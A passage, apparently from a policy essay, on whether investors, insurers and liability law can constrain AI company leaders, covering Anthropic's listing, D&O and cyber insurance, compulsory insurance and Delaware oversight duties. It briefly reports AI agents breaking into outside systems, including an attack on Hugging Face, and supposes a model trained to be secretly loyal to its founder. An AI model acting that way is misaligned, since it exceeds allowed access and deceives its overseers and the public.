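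Musk's critics were therefore too few to affect the sale. This is strong evidence that investors' dislike of his control did not cost him enough to make him give any of it up, but only weak evidence that they approved of it, since many may have disliked it and bought anyway.

### Anthropic's price, and what it can show

Anthropic's buyers also had little say. The founders and employees, rather than investors, now seem to hold the power to overrule the trust, so buyers apparently invested without the kill switch that Fried and Reiter had praised six months earlier.

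Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale by 19%, to 980 million, and investors paid $83 each, above the company's indicated range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, Mint reports. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, up about 34%, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at $97 and fell below $83 within days.

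Investors disagreed about whether the shares were worth buying. BlackRock requested roughly $10 billion of shares and received only about half, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej* (Krog, 2026) reports that PFA, Denmark's largest pension company, stayed out because it considered the risk too great. PKA, a Danish pension fund that had invested early, made large gains, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026).

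None of these prices shows how much investors would pay for better controls on Anthropic's leaders, because buyers price growth and governance together. An investor who pays $97 a share might think it would be worth $100 if the company were perfectly governed and take off 3% for weak governance, or might think it would be worth $120 and take off about 19%.

Comparing the two listings also gives little evidence of what investors demand. SpaceX, which one man controls, rose 19% on its first day, and Anthropic, where founders and trustees share control, rose 17%. A first-day rise measures how far the banks set the offer price below what buyers would pay that day, so a badly governed company could have the larger rise.

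The later fall in the share price is just as ambiguous. On the day Anthropic listed, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell for the sixth trading day in a row and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.3%, as investors worried that spending on AI would take too long to pay off. Insiders other than the founders could also sell about 315 million shares from the first day, which greatly increased the number available to buyers. Either would be enough to lower the price even if investors' views of the trust had not changed.

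A cleaner test would be to measure how a public company's share price changed on the day it unexpectedly gave its directors more power over a founder. If the price jumped while its competitors' prices did not, the difference would be a rough estimate of what investors thought the control was worth. That estimate would not include any benefit to people who owned no shares.

The sale does show that Anthropic's founders did not have to offer more. At $83, some investors wanted more shares than they could get, so a founder considering an extra control on himself to please the market could reasonably have decided against it. The fall in Anthropic's share price below $83 may make investors more demanding when OpenAI sells its shares, but their demands could weaken OpenAI's controls. Fortune's article on Fried and Reiter's paper quotes a prediction that if OpenAI's structure makes a reasonable valuation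 hard to get, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement, which puts the mission before shareholders on safety matters.

### Investors who own a little of everything

Index funds and large pension funds have a stronger motive than other shareholders to want internal controls, because they own part of nearly every listed company and so bear part of the harm that an AI company does to others. In the earlier example, requiring approval for every sensitive use of a model would cost the AI company $3 billion and prevent $50 billion of harm. If $20 billion of that harm would fall on other listed companies, a fund that owns 5% of each of them and 5% of the AI company would lose $150 million through the AI company and save $1 billion through the others, so it should want the control. The fund may recover some of the $150 million, since it also owns the competitors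 that would gain the delayed customers.

The fund's managers have much less at stake. A manager who charges 0.05% a year on the fund's assets would collect about $425,000 more a year from that net gain of $850 million. The manager's rivals would get the same benefit without paying for the campaign. Pension funds have a better reason to act because they work for their members and don't depend on fees, but each still bears its own costs and shares the gains with other investors.

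The motive also applies only to harm that lowers share prices. If a leader used AI to disable a rival's factories, an index fund would have a financial reason to object. But if he used it to gain quiet influence over a government, listed companies might be unaffected or even profit, and a fund that cared only about its returns would have no reason to object.

Pension funds have acted as owners of the whole market, but mainly to defend shareholders' rights. Levine and his fellow signatories argued that SpaceX would become "an unavoidable holding" once it joined the main share indexes, so its governance affected them. CNA's *New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure* reports that SpaceX had sought early entry to the Nasdaq 100 index, and Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* notes that several states challenged the index providers Nasdaq and FTSE Russell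 over such fast-tracking. The pension funds' exposure was fairly small at first, because most index funds count only the shares that the public can trade, and the $75 billion that SpaceX sold was about 4% of its value.

AkademikerPension went further and kept SpaceX out of the part of its portfolio that follows an index, so a fund can refuse an "unavoidable" holding. But the fund expected to hold OpenAI through an index once OpenAI listed, and it objected to Musk's control of SpaceX and to the price, without mentioning xAI's models.

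Some large investors have asked companies about AI. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a union's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for that use. The proposal won more than a third of the votes, but it concerned how Apple treats its workers and the public. A fund that wanted to constrain leaders would have to ask for something more specific, such as a director who doesn't answer to the founders and who reads the logs of the founders' model use.

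Investors will probably have another chance to ask Anthropic for governance changes. The company had about $250 billion after its listing, according to Mint, and roughly $900 billion of commitments to buy computing power and data-centre capacity. It will have to raise more money unless its revenue covers the difference. For now, it has enough to ignore a demand from any one shareholder, and a weak share price may do little to change its leaders' priorities.

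## Insurers as enforcers of internal controls

Investors share an AI company's gains as well as its losses, so they may accept a risky shortcut if it pays well enough on average. An insurer collects the same premium whether or not the shortcut succeeds, but has to pay if it goes wrong. Insurers should therefore want careful controls more than investors do, at least where the controls would prevent losses the insurer covers.

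### How an insurer can impose a control

An insurer may worry that an AI company's founder could copy a model's weights without anyone's approval. It can ask about this on the application form and charge less if a second person has to agree. It can also make two-person approval a condition of cover and send an inspector to check that the rule works. If the company won't cooperate, the insurer can lower the limit (the most it will pay) or exclude some kinds of loss from the policy. If the company lied on the form or broke a condition, the insurer can refuse to pay after a loss.

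Insurers have used these tools to make several industries safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts how American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, and how nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Trout works for an insurance start-up that covers AI, so he has a stake in the argument, but he accepts that insurance can also make people careless because somebody else pays for their accidents. He argues that insurers still reduce harm when their customers would otherwise have too little reason to take care. He thinks AI companies fit this description because they are racing one another and would have too few assets to pay for the harm from a large enough disaster.

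These precedents mostly concern equipment safety. To constrain an AI company's leaders, an insurer would have to impose conditions on the people who decide whether to buy its policy.

### Multi-factor login after the ransomware losses

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking, is the best recent test of whether insurers can change how companies run themselves. For years insurers asked little of their customers. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) reviewed the evidence and found few signs that insurers were getting customers to improve their security before an attack. Insurers did more to organise help afterwards.

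Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. The insurance broker Marsh reported that cyber insurance prices in the United States more than doubled during 2021. Many insurers began to turn away customers without multi-factor login, which requires a code or physical key as well as a password. Trout reports that insurers now agree on demanding it and scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

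A customer that gives a false answer on its application can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor login for administrators' accounts, but Travelers alleged that it had protected only its firewall this way. Within two months the company agreed to rescind the policy, which cancelled it as if it had never existed. According to Travelers, the chief executive was among those who had signed the statement.

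It is harder to show that insurers' demands made companies safer. For a 2018 study, Shauhin Talesh attended industry conferences and interviewed insurers and brokers. He found that insurers acted as "compliance managers", giving customers training, advice and help after a breach. This is good evidence that insurers influence companies' procedures, but not that their customers have fewer breaches. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, writing in 2022, describe insurers that focused on getting victims back to work quickly, often by paying the ransom, then became strict about prevention once losses mounted. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not show whether insurers' demands improved security, because companies with good security find it easier to buy insurance.

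Insurers can also make a company less willing to learn from its failures. Trout notes that the lawyers that cyber insurers provide after an attack have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because a written finding could help prove negligence in court.

Insurers could easily demand multi-factor login because it is cheap, they can often test for it from outside, and it prevented a kind of claim they were already paying in large numbers. Independent review of a chief executive's model use has almost none of these advantages. An outside scan cannot show whether the founder is exempt from logging, and no insurer has a large number of claims from founders' misuse of models. Insurers might also never discover a false answer. Travelers learned about the logins because the attack led to a claim, but a chief executive who successfully misuses a model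 may not cause one.

### Insurance for the leaders themselves

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays claims made against a company's leaders personally, so its insurers should have the most reason to care how leaders behave. It has three parts. Side A pays for a leader when the company cannot because it is insolvent or the law forbids it. Side B reimburses the company when it pays a leader's costs, and Side C covers the company itself when shareholders sue over its statements to investors.

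The chipmaker Nvidia reportedly bought only Side A, with a limit of up to $900 million, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a customer. One shareholder then sued him and the company for allegedly misleading investors, and another sued him and the directors on the company's behalf, alleging oversight failures, among other things. Neither shareholder has proved the allegations. Nvidia will probably have to pay for the first suit itself. Side A matters more in the second, because Delaware law generally forbids a company to reimburse its directors for what they pay to settle a suit brought on its behalf.

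For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and the managers who buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. They found that D&O insurers did almost nothing to monitor their customers or make them change, even though an insurer can have hundreds of millions of dollars riding on a board's oversight. Insurers did consider governance when setting the price, including a company's culture and its managers' character, but they mostly left the company alone after selling the policy. Managers choose the insurer, and they had little wish to buy supervision of themselves.

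These interviews are about two decades old, but a founder who dislikes an insurer's questions can still ask his broker to find another insurer, and he is spending the company's money either way. Baker and Griffith suggested requiring companies to publish what they pay for D&O insurance, so that investors could read a high price as a warning. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed rising D&O costs before it listed. The increase could reflect insurers' judgement of its leaders, but insurers would also charge more simply because listed companies face more shareholder lawsuits.

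Directors and officers (D&O) insurance typically excludes the conduct that matters most here, including deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal personal profit. If a chief executive had a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, and a court found that he had done so on purpose, his insurer would owe him nothing and so would have no financial reason to stop him.

The exclusion usually takes effect only after a final court ruling, and most suits settle before then, so the insurer often pays anyway. Policies also generally treat each leader separately, so the insurer could refuse to cover the chief executive and still have to pay for directors who honestly failed to notice what he was doing. The insurer therefore has a better reason to ask whether the directors see the chief executive's logs than about his character.

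Many cyber policies have a similar gap. They cover damage by a rogue employee unless that person belongs to a small group of senior executives, often called the control group. An insurer offering these terms has a much stronger financial reason to care whether an engineer can steal the model weights than whether the founder can.

According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, said that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the AI companies' voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny D&O cover. Leaders who ignored the warning would then risk their own money. But they might also discourage staff from writing warnings down, much as lawyers did after cyberattacks. Denying cover only to leaders who had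 received a report and done nothing would reduce this danger without removing it.

Leaders can also do without an outside insurer. In 2020 Tesla did not renew its D&O policy because it considered the premiums disproportionately high, and Elon Musk agreed to cover the directors personally for a time. The board concluded that this would not impair the directors' independence, since Musk was bound by contract to pay. Even so, the directors who were supposed to supervise him relied on him for protection against lawsuits. Few founders could afford this, but several leaders of AI companies now can.

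### What insurers will sell to AI companies

Most insurance cover for AI in 2026 is unintended. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers have begun to exclude AI, starting with general liability policies, which pay when a company injures people or damages their property. The Insurance Services Office, an industry body that writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That figure overstates how many customers have lost cover, because some insurers adopt the standard forms automatically and may never use them.

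National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that the exclusions will spread to D&O insurance, perhaps even to losses from breaches of a company's own AI governance policies. Insurers would then have no remaining reason to care whether leaders follow those policies. But leaders would be personally exposed to claims that the company could not cover, and outside directors might refuse to serve unless they could see what the chief executive was doing. An exclusion could therefore strengthen internal controls more than coverage from an insurer that never checks on the company.

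Specialist insurers are moving in the other direction. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Trout works for and a former Anthropic employee co-founded, has written a standard for AI agents and insures agents that meet it. Before setting a price, specialist insurers often run simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, in effect auditing the product. They learn little from these tests about the people in charge. Bloomberg Law also points out that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a policy would probably not cover an unreleased model that a founder uses to research his critics.

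Coverage limits are also tiny compared with the harm insurers are worried about. An October 2025 Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that people disputed the figure.

| | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
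| Munich Re's highest limit for errors by AI models | $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, October 2025 (disputed) | about $300 million | The Decoder |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors over copyright | $1.5 billion | The Decoder |
| Worldwide cost of the NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | about $10 billion | Trout |
| Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States | about $16 trillion | Trout |

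George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers are willing to pay for billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's registration statement as warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement.

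The incidents of 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have made this shortage more visible but have not ended it. The Journal's report quoted insurers who estimated the largest companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers specialise in AI and benefit when customers are frightened, so their estimate may be too high.

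### Paying for their own losses

A company that cannot buy insurance can set aside its own money to cover losses. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI has considered both doing this and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the company it insures. Trout doubts that a captive could be a real check, because it isn't independent of its owner. If OpenAI's captive demanded Altman's logs, for example, it would be demanding them from the head of its own parent company.

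Anthropic has about $250 billion after its listing, so it can easily insure itself and do without a $50 million policy if the insurer attaches an awkward condition.

A discount on the premium wouldn't do much to persuade it either. An AI company with a 2% chance each year of a loss that costs its insurer $1 billion would have expected claims of $20 million a year. If independent review of the leaders' model use halved that chance, expected claims would fall by $10 million a year, and the insurer could pass on all of the saving as a lower premium. But Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the saving is worth less than an hour and a half of its revenue. If the review delayed Anthropic's products enough to lose it one day's revenue a year, it would cost the company about 18 times what it saved.

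Insurers charge more than the claims they expect to pay when they are unsure of the risk, so the actual discount might be larger. Even if it were five times as large, it would equal less than seven hours of revenue. With a coverage limit of $50 million instead of $1 billion, the control would save only $500,000 a year in expected claims.

Refusing to insure a company can influence it much more than raising the price, but only if the company needs the policy. Trout describes how insurers restricted terrorism cover or left the market after losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Major construction projects stalled because banks often would not lend without terrorism cover. AI companies need insurance for their data centres, but Aon calls data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", so an insurer that withheld cover over a founder's conduct would probably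 lose the business to a competitor.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require AI companies to carry liability insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes this for the developers of the most advanced AI. He is responding to plans for the state to license private bodies to certify developers' safety. Developers would usually choose and pay these bodies, which Weil compares to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies competed for issuers' business and so had reason to be lenient. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous company.

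Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, tasks that require little knowledge of AI. Insurers would judge the risk, charge more when they could not see what a developer was doing, and demand fixes during the year. They would reassess when a developer made a major change, such as starting a new frontier training run or deciding to publish a model's weights. Developers would remain liable for the harm they cause and would bear part of each loss, which would give them a reason to be careful.

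If the law required $50 billion of cover instead of $1 billion and the probabilities stayed the same, halving the risk would cut expected claims by $500 million a year, or almost three days of Anthropic's revenue. That is enough for a finance chief to notice, and the company could not avoid the insurer's conditions by going uninsured. However, insurers will not currently write anywhere near $50 billion of cover, so the minimum would have to start far lower or the government would have to share the risk.

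Insurers may have too little reliable data to price AI risk, and EconoFact lists this among the reasons they hesitate to cover large AI losses. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and that they can charge more where evidence is thin. Trout cites nuclear insurers, who estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Trout also notes that testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour is fairly cheap.

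Insurers can assess the risk from models more easily than the risk from leaders. An insurer can run a model through 10,000 simulated break-ins in an afternoon, but it can't test how a chief executive responds to temptation this way. It would have to rely on broad comparisons, such as fraud investigators' finding that executives' schemes cost more and last longer than employees' schemes. Those comparisons are too crude to justify charging one founder a higher premium than another. But an insurer can require a control without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login.

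Correlated losses are a bigger problem. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house because thousands of other customers had no fire that year. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, one flaw in it, such as a hidden loyalty, could lead them all to claim at once. Asianet Newsable quotes Kalinich as saying that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

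Weil accepts that private insurance cannot cover the worst disasters and that premiums would not reflect them, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests a government backstop and a rule that every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. The rule would give each company a reason to care whether its rivals' leaders were under control. He also argues that measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring of AI agents, would also prevent many catastrophes. This is plausible for accidents with agents but less plausible for catastrophes caused by leaders, because a company can contain its agents well while letting its founder do as he likes.

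Insurers might also be too dependent on their customers to be strict with them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an insurer that covered five of them and lost one would lose about a fifth of that business. Weil says that insurers who charge too little will lose money on claims. But losing a client costs the insurer money this year, while the disaster may be ten years away, and by then the underwriter who approved the policy will probably have changed jobs. Brokers also press insurers to be lenient. Marsh told leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step", and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. A legal minimum would stop developers from going uninsured, but they could still choose the most lenient insurer that met it.

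Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. AI companies would insure one another, so one company's recklessness would raise everyone's costs, and no company could leave for a less strict insurer if all the others had joined. Nuclear operators have a mutual of this kind. But the AI companies' chief executives would have great influence over who sat on the mutual's board, and they might find it easy to agree on strict rules for agents and engineers while exempting themselves. The main reason to hope otherwise is their rivalry, since each has something to gain from limits on the others.

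Even compulsory insurance would not cover leaders' worst conduct unless the law extended it to deliberate wrongdoing. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured causes wilfully. Weil's essay does not discuss this problem. Motor insurance offers a possible solution. In Britain, someone whom a driver injures on purpose can generally still get compensation from the driver's insurer or from a fund that insurers pay for, which can then try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for AI would make insurers compensate the victims of a chief executive's deliberate misuse and then pursue the executive for the money. Few executives could repay the full amount, so insurers would have a reason to check who could stop such misuse before selling the policy.

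## Liability of the company and of its directors and officers

An insurer cares how an AI company behaves because somebody might win a claim against the company. People the company injures can sue for damages. Shareholders can sue directors and officers for failing to supervise the company, and investors who relied on a false statement can sue over it. These claims differ in how well they work against a leader who deliberately misuses a model.

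### Claims by people the company injures

A person suing an AI company for negligence has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. The company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for leaving its founder's model use out of the logs even if every competitor did the same.

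A court that reasons this way weighs the cost of a precaution against all the harm it would prevent. The company in the earlier example refused a $5 billion two-person rule because it would bear only $2 billion of the $50 billion of harm the rule would prevent. If victims could recover the rest from the company, it would accept the rule.

Victims cannot collect more than the company has. Suppose a model caused $5 trillion of harm and its developer had $250 billion in assets, about what Anthropic had after its listing. The company would then bear at most 5% of the harm. If the chance of the disaster was one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but the company would expect to pay at most $250 million, so it would turn down a control that cost $1 billion a year and removed the danger entirely. In general, a company expects to pay at most *p* × min(*H*, *A*), where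 *p* is the chance of the disaster, *H* is the harm and *A* is the company's assets.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. A safeguard that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save such a company nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it.

The 5% may be too low, since victims could also claim the business itself. At $83 a share Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which would raise the figure to 22%, but a company that had just caused a disaster would probably be worth far less. Its leaders would lose even less, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts. A founder who had not personally done anything wrong could lose at most his $20 billion stake, or 0.4% of the harm.

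The ceiling matters much less for the harms that people are suing over now. New Mexico won a $375 million penalty against Meta after a jury found 75,000 violations, and then an order for Meta to pay $567 million to repair the damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The two sums together equal about five days of Anthropic's revenue. Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for a whole quarter, and large enough to make a finance chief look into the cause. These cases were about social media, and the equivalent cases about AI models had not reached a verdict by early December 2026.

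OpenAI is defending three lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument matters because people injured by a defective product often don't need to prove that its maker was careless. If a court accepts that argument, claimants will have to prove negligence, using records that mostly belong to the company.

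Claimants can avoid the limit that a company's assets place on damages by asking for a court order instead of money. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). A bankrupt company would still have to obey such an order. But both cases are about dangerous models, and a court could grant everything the claimants want without restricting how a chief executive uses a safe one.

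Weil, who proposed compulsory insurance, also suggests a way to address the limit on what a company can pay. He would let courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays while it still can. Courts would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, which seems hard but not obviously harder than what insurers do.

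### Suing the leader in person

Florida's main lawsuit, filed on 1 June 2026, is the clearest test of whether outsiders harmed by an AI company can hold its leader personally liable. It names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, and its claims include negligence, fraud and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI compressed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to beat a Google launch. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him, so the case against him could end before a court examines what he did.

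Much of Florida's evidence against Altman came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, including Greg Brockman's diary and Tasha McCauley's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". Musk lost, but his lawsuit gave other claimants evidence about Altman's conduct. A leader who expects such evidence to come out has some reason to behave well, but also some reason to avoid keeping written records.

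Florida accuses Altman of recklessness about a public product. The law would be harsher on a leader who deliberately used a model to injure someone. People are personally liable for wrongs they commit, whoever employs them, and American bankruptcy law generally doesn't cancel debts for malicious injury. The victim also wouldn't need to argue about what a reasonable company does.

Deliberate misuse is easier to punish than carelessness once a victim has the evidence, but the victim is much less likely to get that evidence. ChatGPT's users have records of their own conversations, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes prosecutors reading the gunman's chat logs before they opened a criminal investigation. A senator whose private messages leaked would have no such record, and would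 have to trace the leak to a chief executive whose model use nobody had logged.

### The duty of oversight

Shareholders may have better access to the evidence, because they can demand some of the company's records before suing on its behalf. In Delaware they can accuse directors of breaching the duty of oversight, which dates from the Caremark case of 1996. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) explains that directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

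Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee the company must prove bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but it does not let them excuse damages for disloyalty, which includes bad faith. Directors have a duty to set up a reporting system, but those who honestly set up a poor one have at worst been careless, so they have not breached that duty.

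Shareholders seldom won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received positive tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no process for managers to report on food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream.

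After two earlier crashes, Boeing expanded its safety reporting to the board, but workers still left the bolts out of a panel that blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed the shareholders' claims over the blowout, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. The judge observed that the shareholders had spent 95 pages describing routine reports and presentations to the board, which tended to show that the directors had been paying attention.

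An AI company could satisfy this standard with a committee that receives regular reports on its models' safety, even if the reports never mentioned the founders' own use of the models. Shareholders would have to persuade a court that leaders' misuse of the models was itself a mission-critical risk. As of June 2026, no final Delaware decision had applied the duty to failures of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*.

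Shareholders' claims against directors are stronger when the directors knowingly let a company break the law, because they have no discretion to do that. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders faced such a claim over Facebook's alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. They settled on the second day of trial in July 2025 for $190 million, about 2% of what shareholders had sought. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* on a newer case accusing Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that the company unlawfully trained AI on creative works and voiceprints. A law requiring AI companies to log their leaders' model use would give shareholders a similar argument against any board that knowingly let the company break it.

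### Officers who stay silent

In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in a case involving McDonald's that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment and of harassing staff himself. The judge reasoned that an officer must report warning signs in his area to his superiors or the board, and that a chief executive's area is normally the whole company. He treated Fairhurst's alleged harassment as a separate breach of the duty of loyalty.

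This gives a head of security a personal reason to speak up. If she knew that the founder had exempted himself from the logs to hide misconduct, and she deliberately told nobody, she might be liable. The threat is weak, since shareholders would have to find out and prove that she acted in bad faith. But it lets her raise the matter with the founder less accusingly, because she can say that the law requires her to report it.

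The founder would be in a worse position than either Boeing's directors or the head of security. If he had secretly trained a model to serve his own interests, shareholders would not need to prove that the company's reporting systems had failed, because he would have been plainly disloyal. His directors could still escape liability by showing that they had a reporting system and that he had given it false information.

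### Public benefit corporations and controlling holders

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, whose directors may openly spend shareholders' money on a control that mostly protects outsiders. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, so the practical difference may be small. Outsiders can't enforce the public purpose, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance it with profit. At a listed company, those shareholders must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, far less than the 3% stake that SpaceX requires. But judges will accept almost any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, and the shareholders most willing to sue may be those who want more profit. A stated mission of building AI safely could help shareholders more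 in an oversight case, as evidence that safety was mission critical.

A controlling shareholder makes it harder to start such a case. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. In December 2025 a Washington court dismissed a case against Starbucks' directors because the shareholders had not shown this. In Delaware courts, the fact that directors owe their seats to a founder is not enough on its own to show that asking them to sue him would be futile.

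Delaware loosened its rules for controlling shareholders in March 2025, after several companies left the state or threatened to. Courts must now generally uphold a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder if either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders have properly approved it. A buyout of the other shareholders needs both approvals. Controlling shareholders also no longer have to pay damages for carelessness in that role.

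These changes would not protect a founder who secretly misused a model, since no committee would have approved it and the exemption does not cover disloyalty. A third change might, because shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can now usually demand only formal records, such as board minutes and papers given to directors, and not emails. Blue Bell's shareholders could build their case on what the minutes left out, but a founder's improper order to an engineer would be in their messages, if it was written down anywhere. Courts can still order a company to produce more when a shareholder has a compelling need and strong evidence, but shareholders often need the messages to get that evidence.

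### Liability for statements about controls

A company that sells shares to the public can be sued over what it has told investors, including about its internal controls. Investors must usually prove that someone made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. If the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale contained a significant false statement, people who bought shares in the sale would not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them. For every $10 that the statement pushed the shares below the $83 sale price, those buyers could lose up to $9.8 billion on the 980 million shares sold. Anthropic's shares have already fallen below $83, but the company would owe nothing for a fall it could show had other causes.

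The directors and the executives who signed the registration statement would also be personally liable, unless they had made a reasonable investigation. A director therefore has good reason to ask for proof before approving a claim that no single person can copy the model weights. Few other legal rules give directors such a direct incentive to check a control.

The closest precedent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The regulator sued the company and its head of security, but not its chief executive. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed a fraud claim to proceed over the company's published description of its access controls and passwords. The regulator dropped the case in November 2025.

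Investors have so far sued over statements about AI that don't concern who supervises an AI company's leaders. In August 2026 a judge let investors pursue claims against the pharmacy company CVS over "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its use of AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. A shareholder has accused Larry Ellison and the rest of Oracle's board of hiding the risks of the company's spending on data centres, as Corso (2026) reports in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*.

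OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but consumer protection law already applies to its statements. Eight states sued it separately on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They want penalties and court orders against misleading claims, which would make OpenAI describe its products more carefully.

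### Whether liability rewards silence

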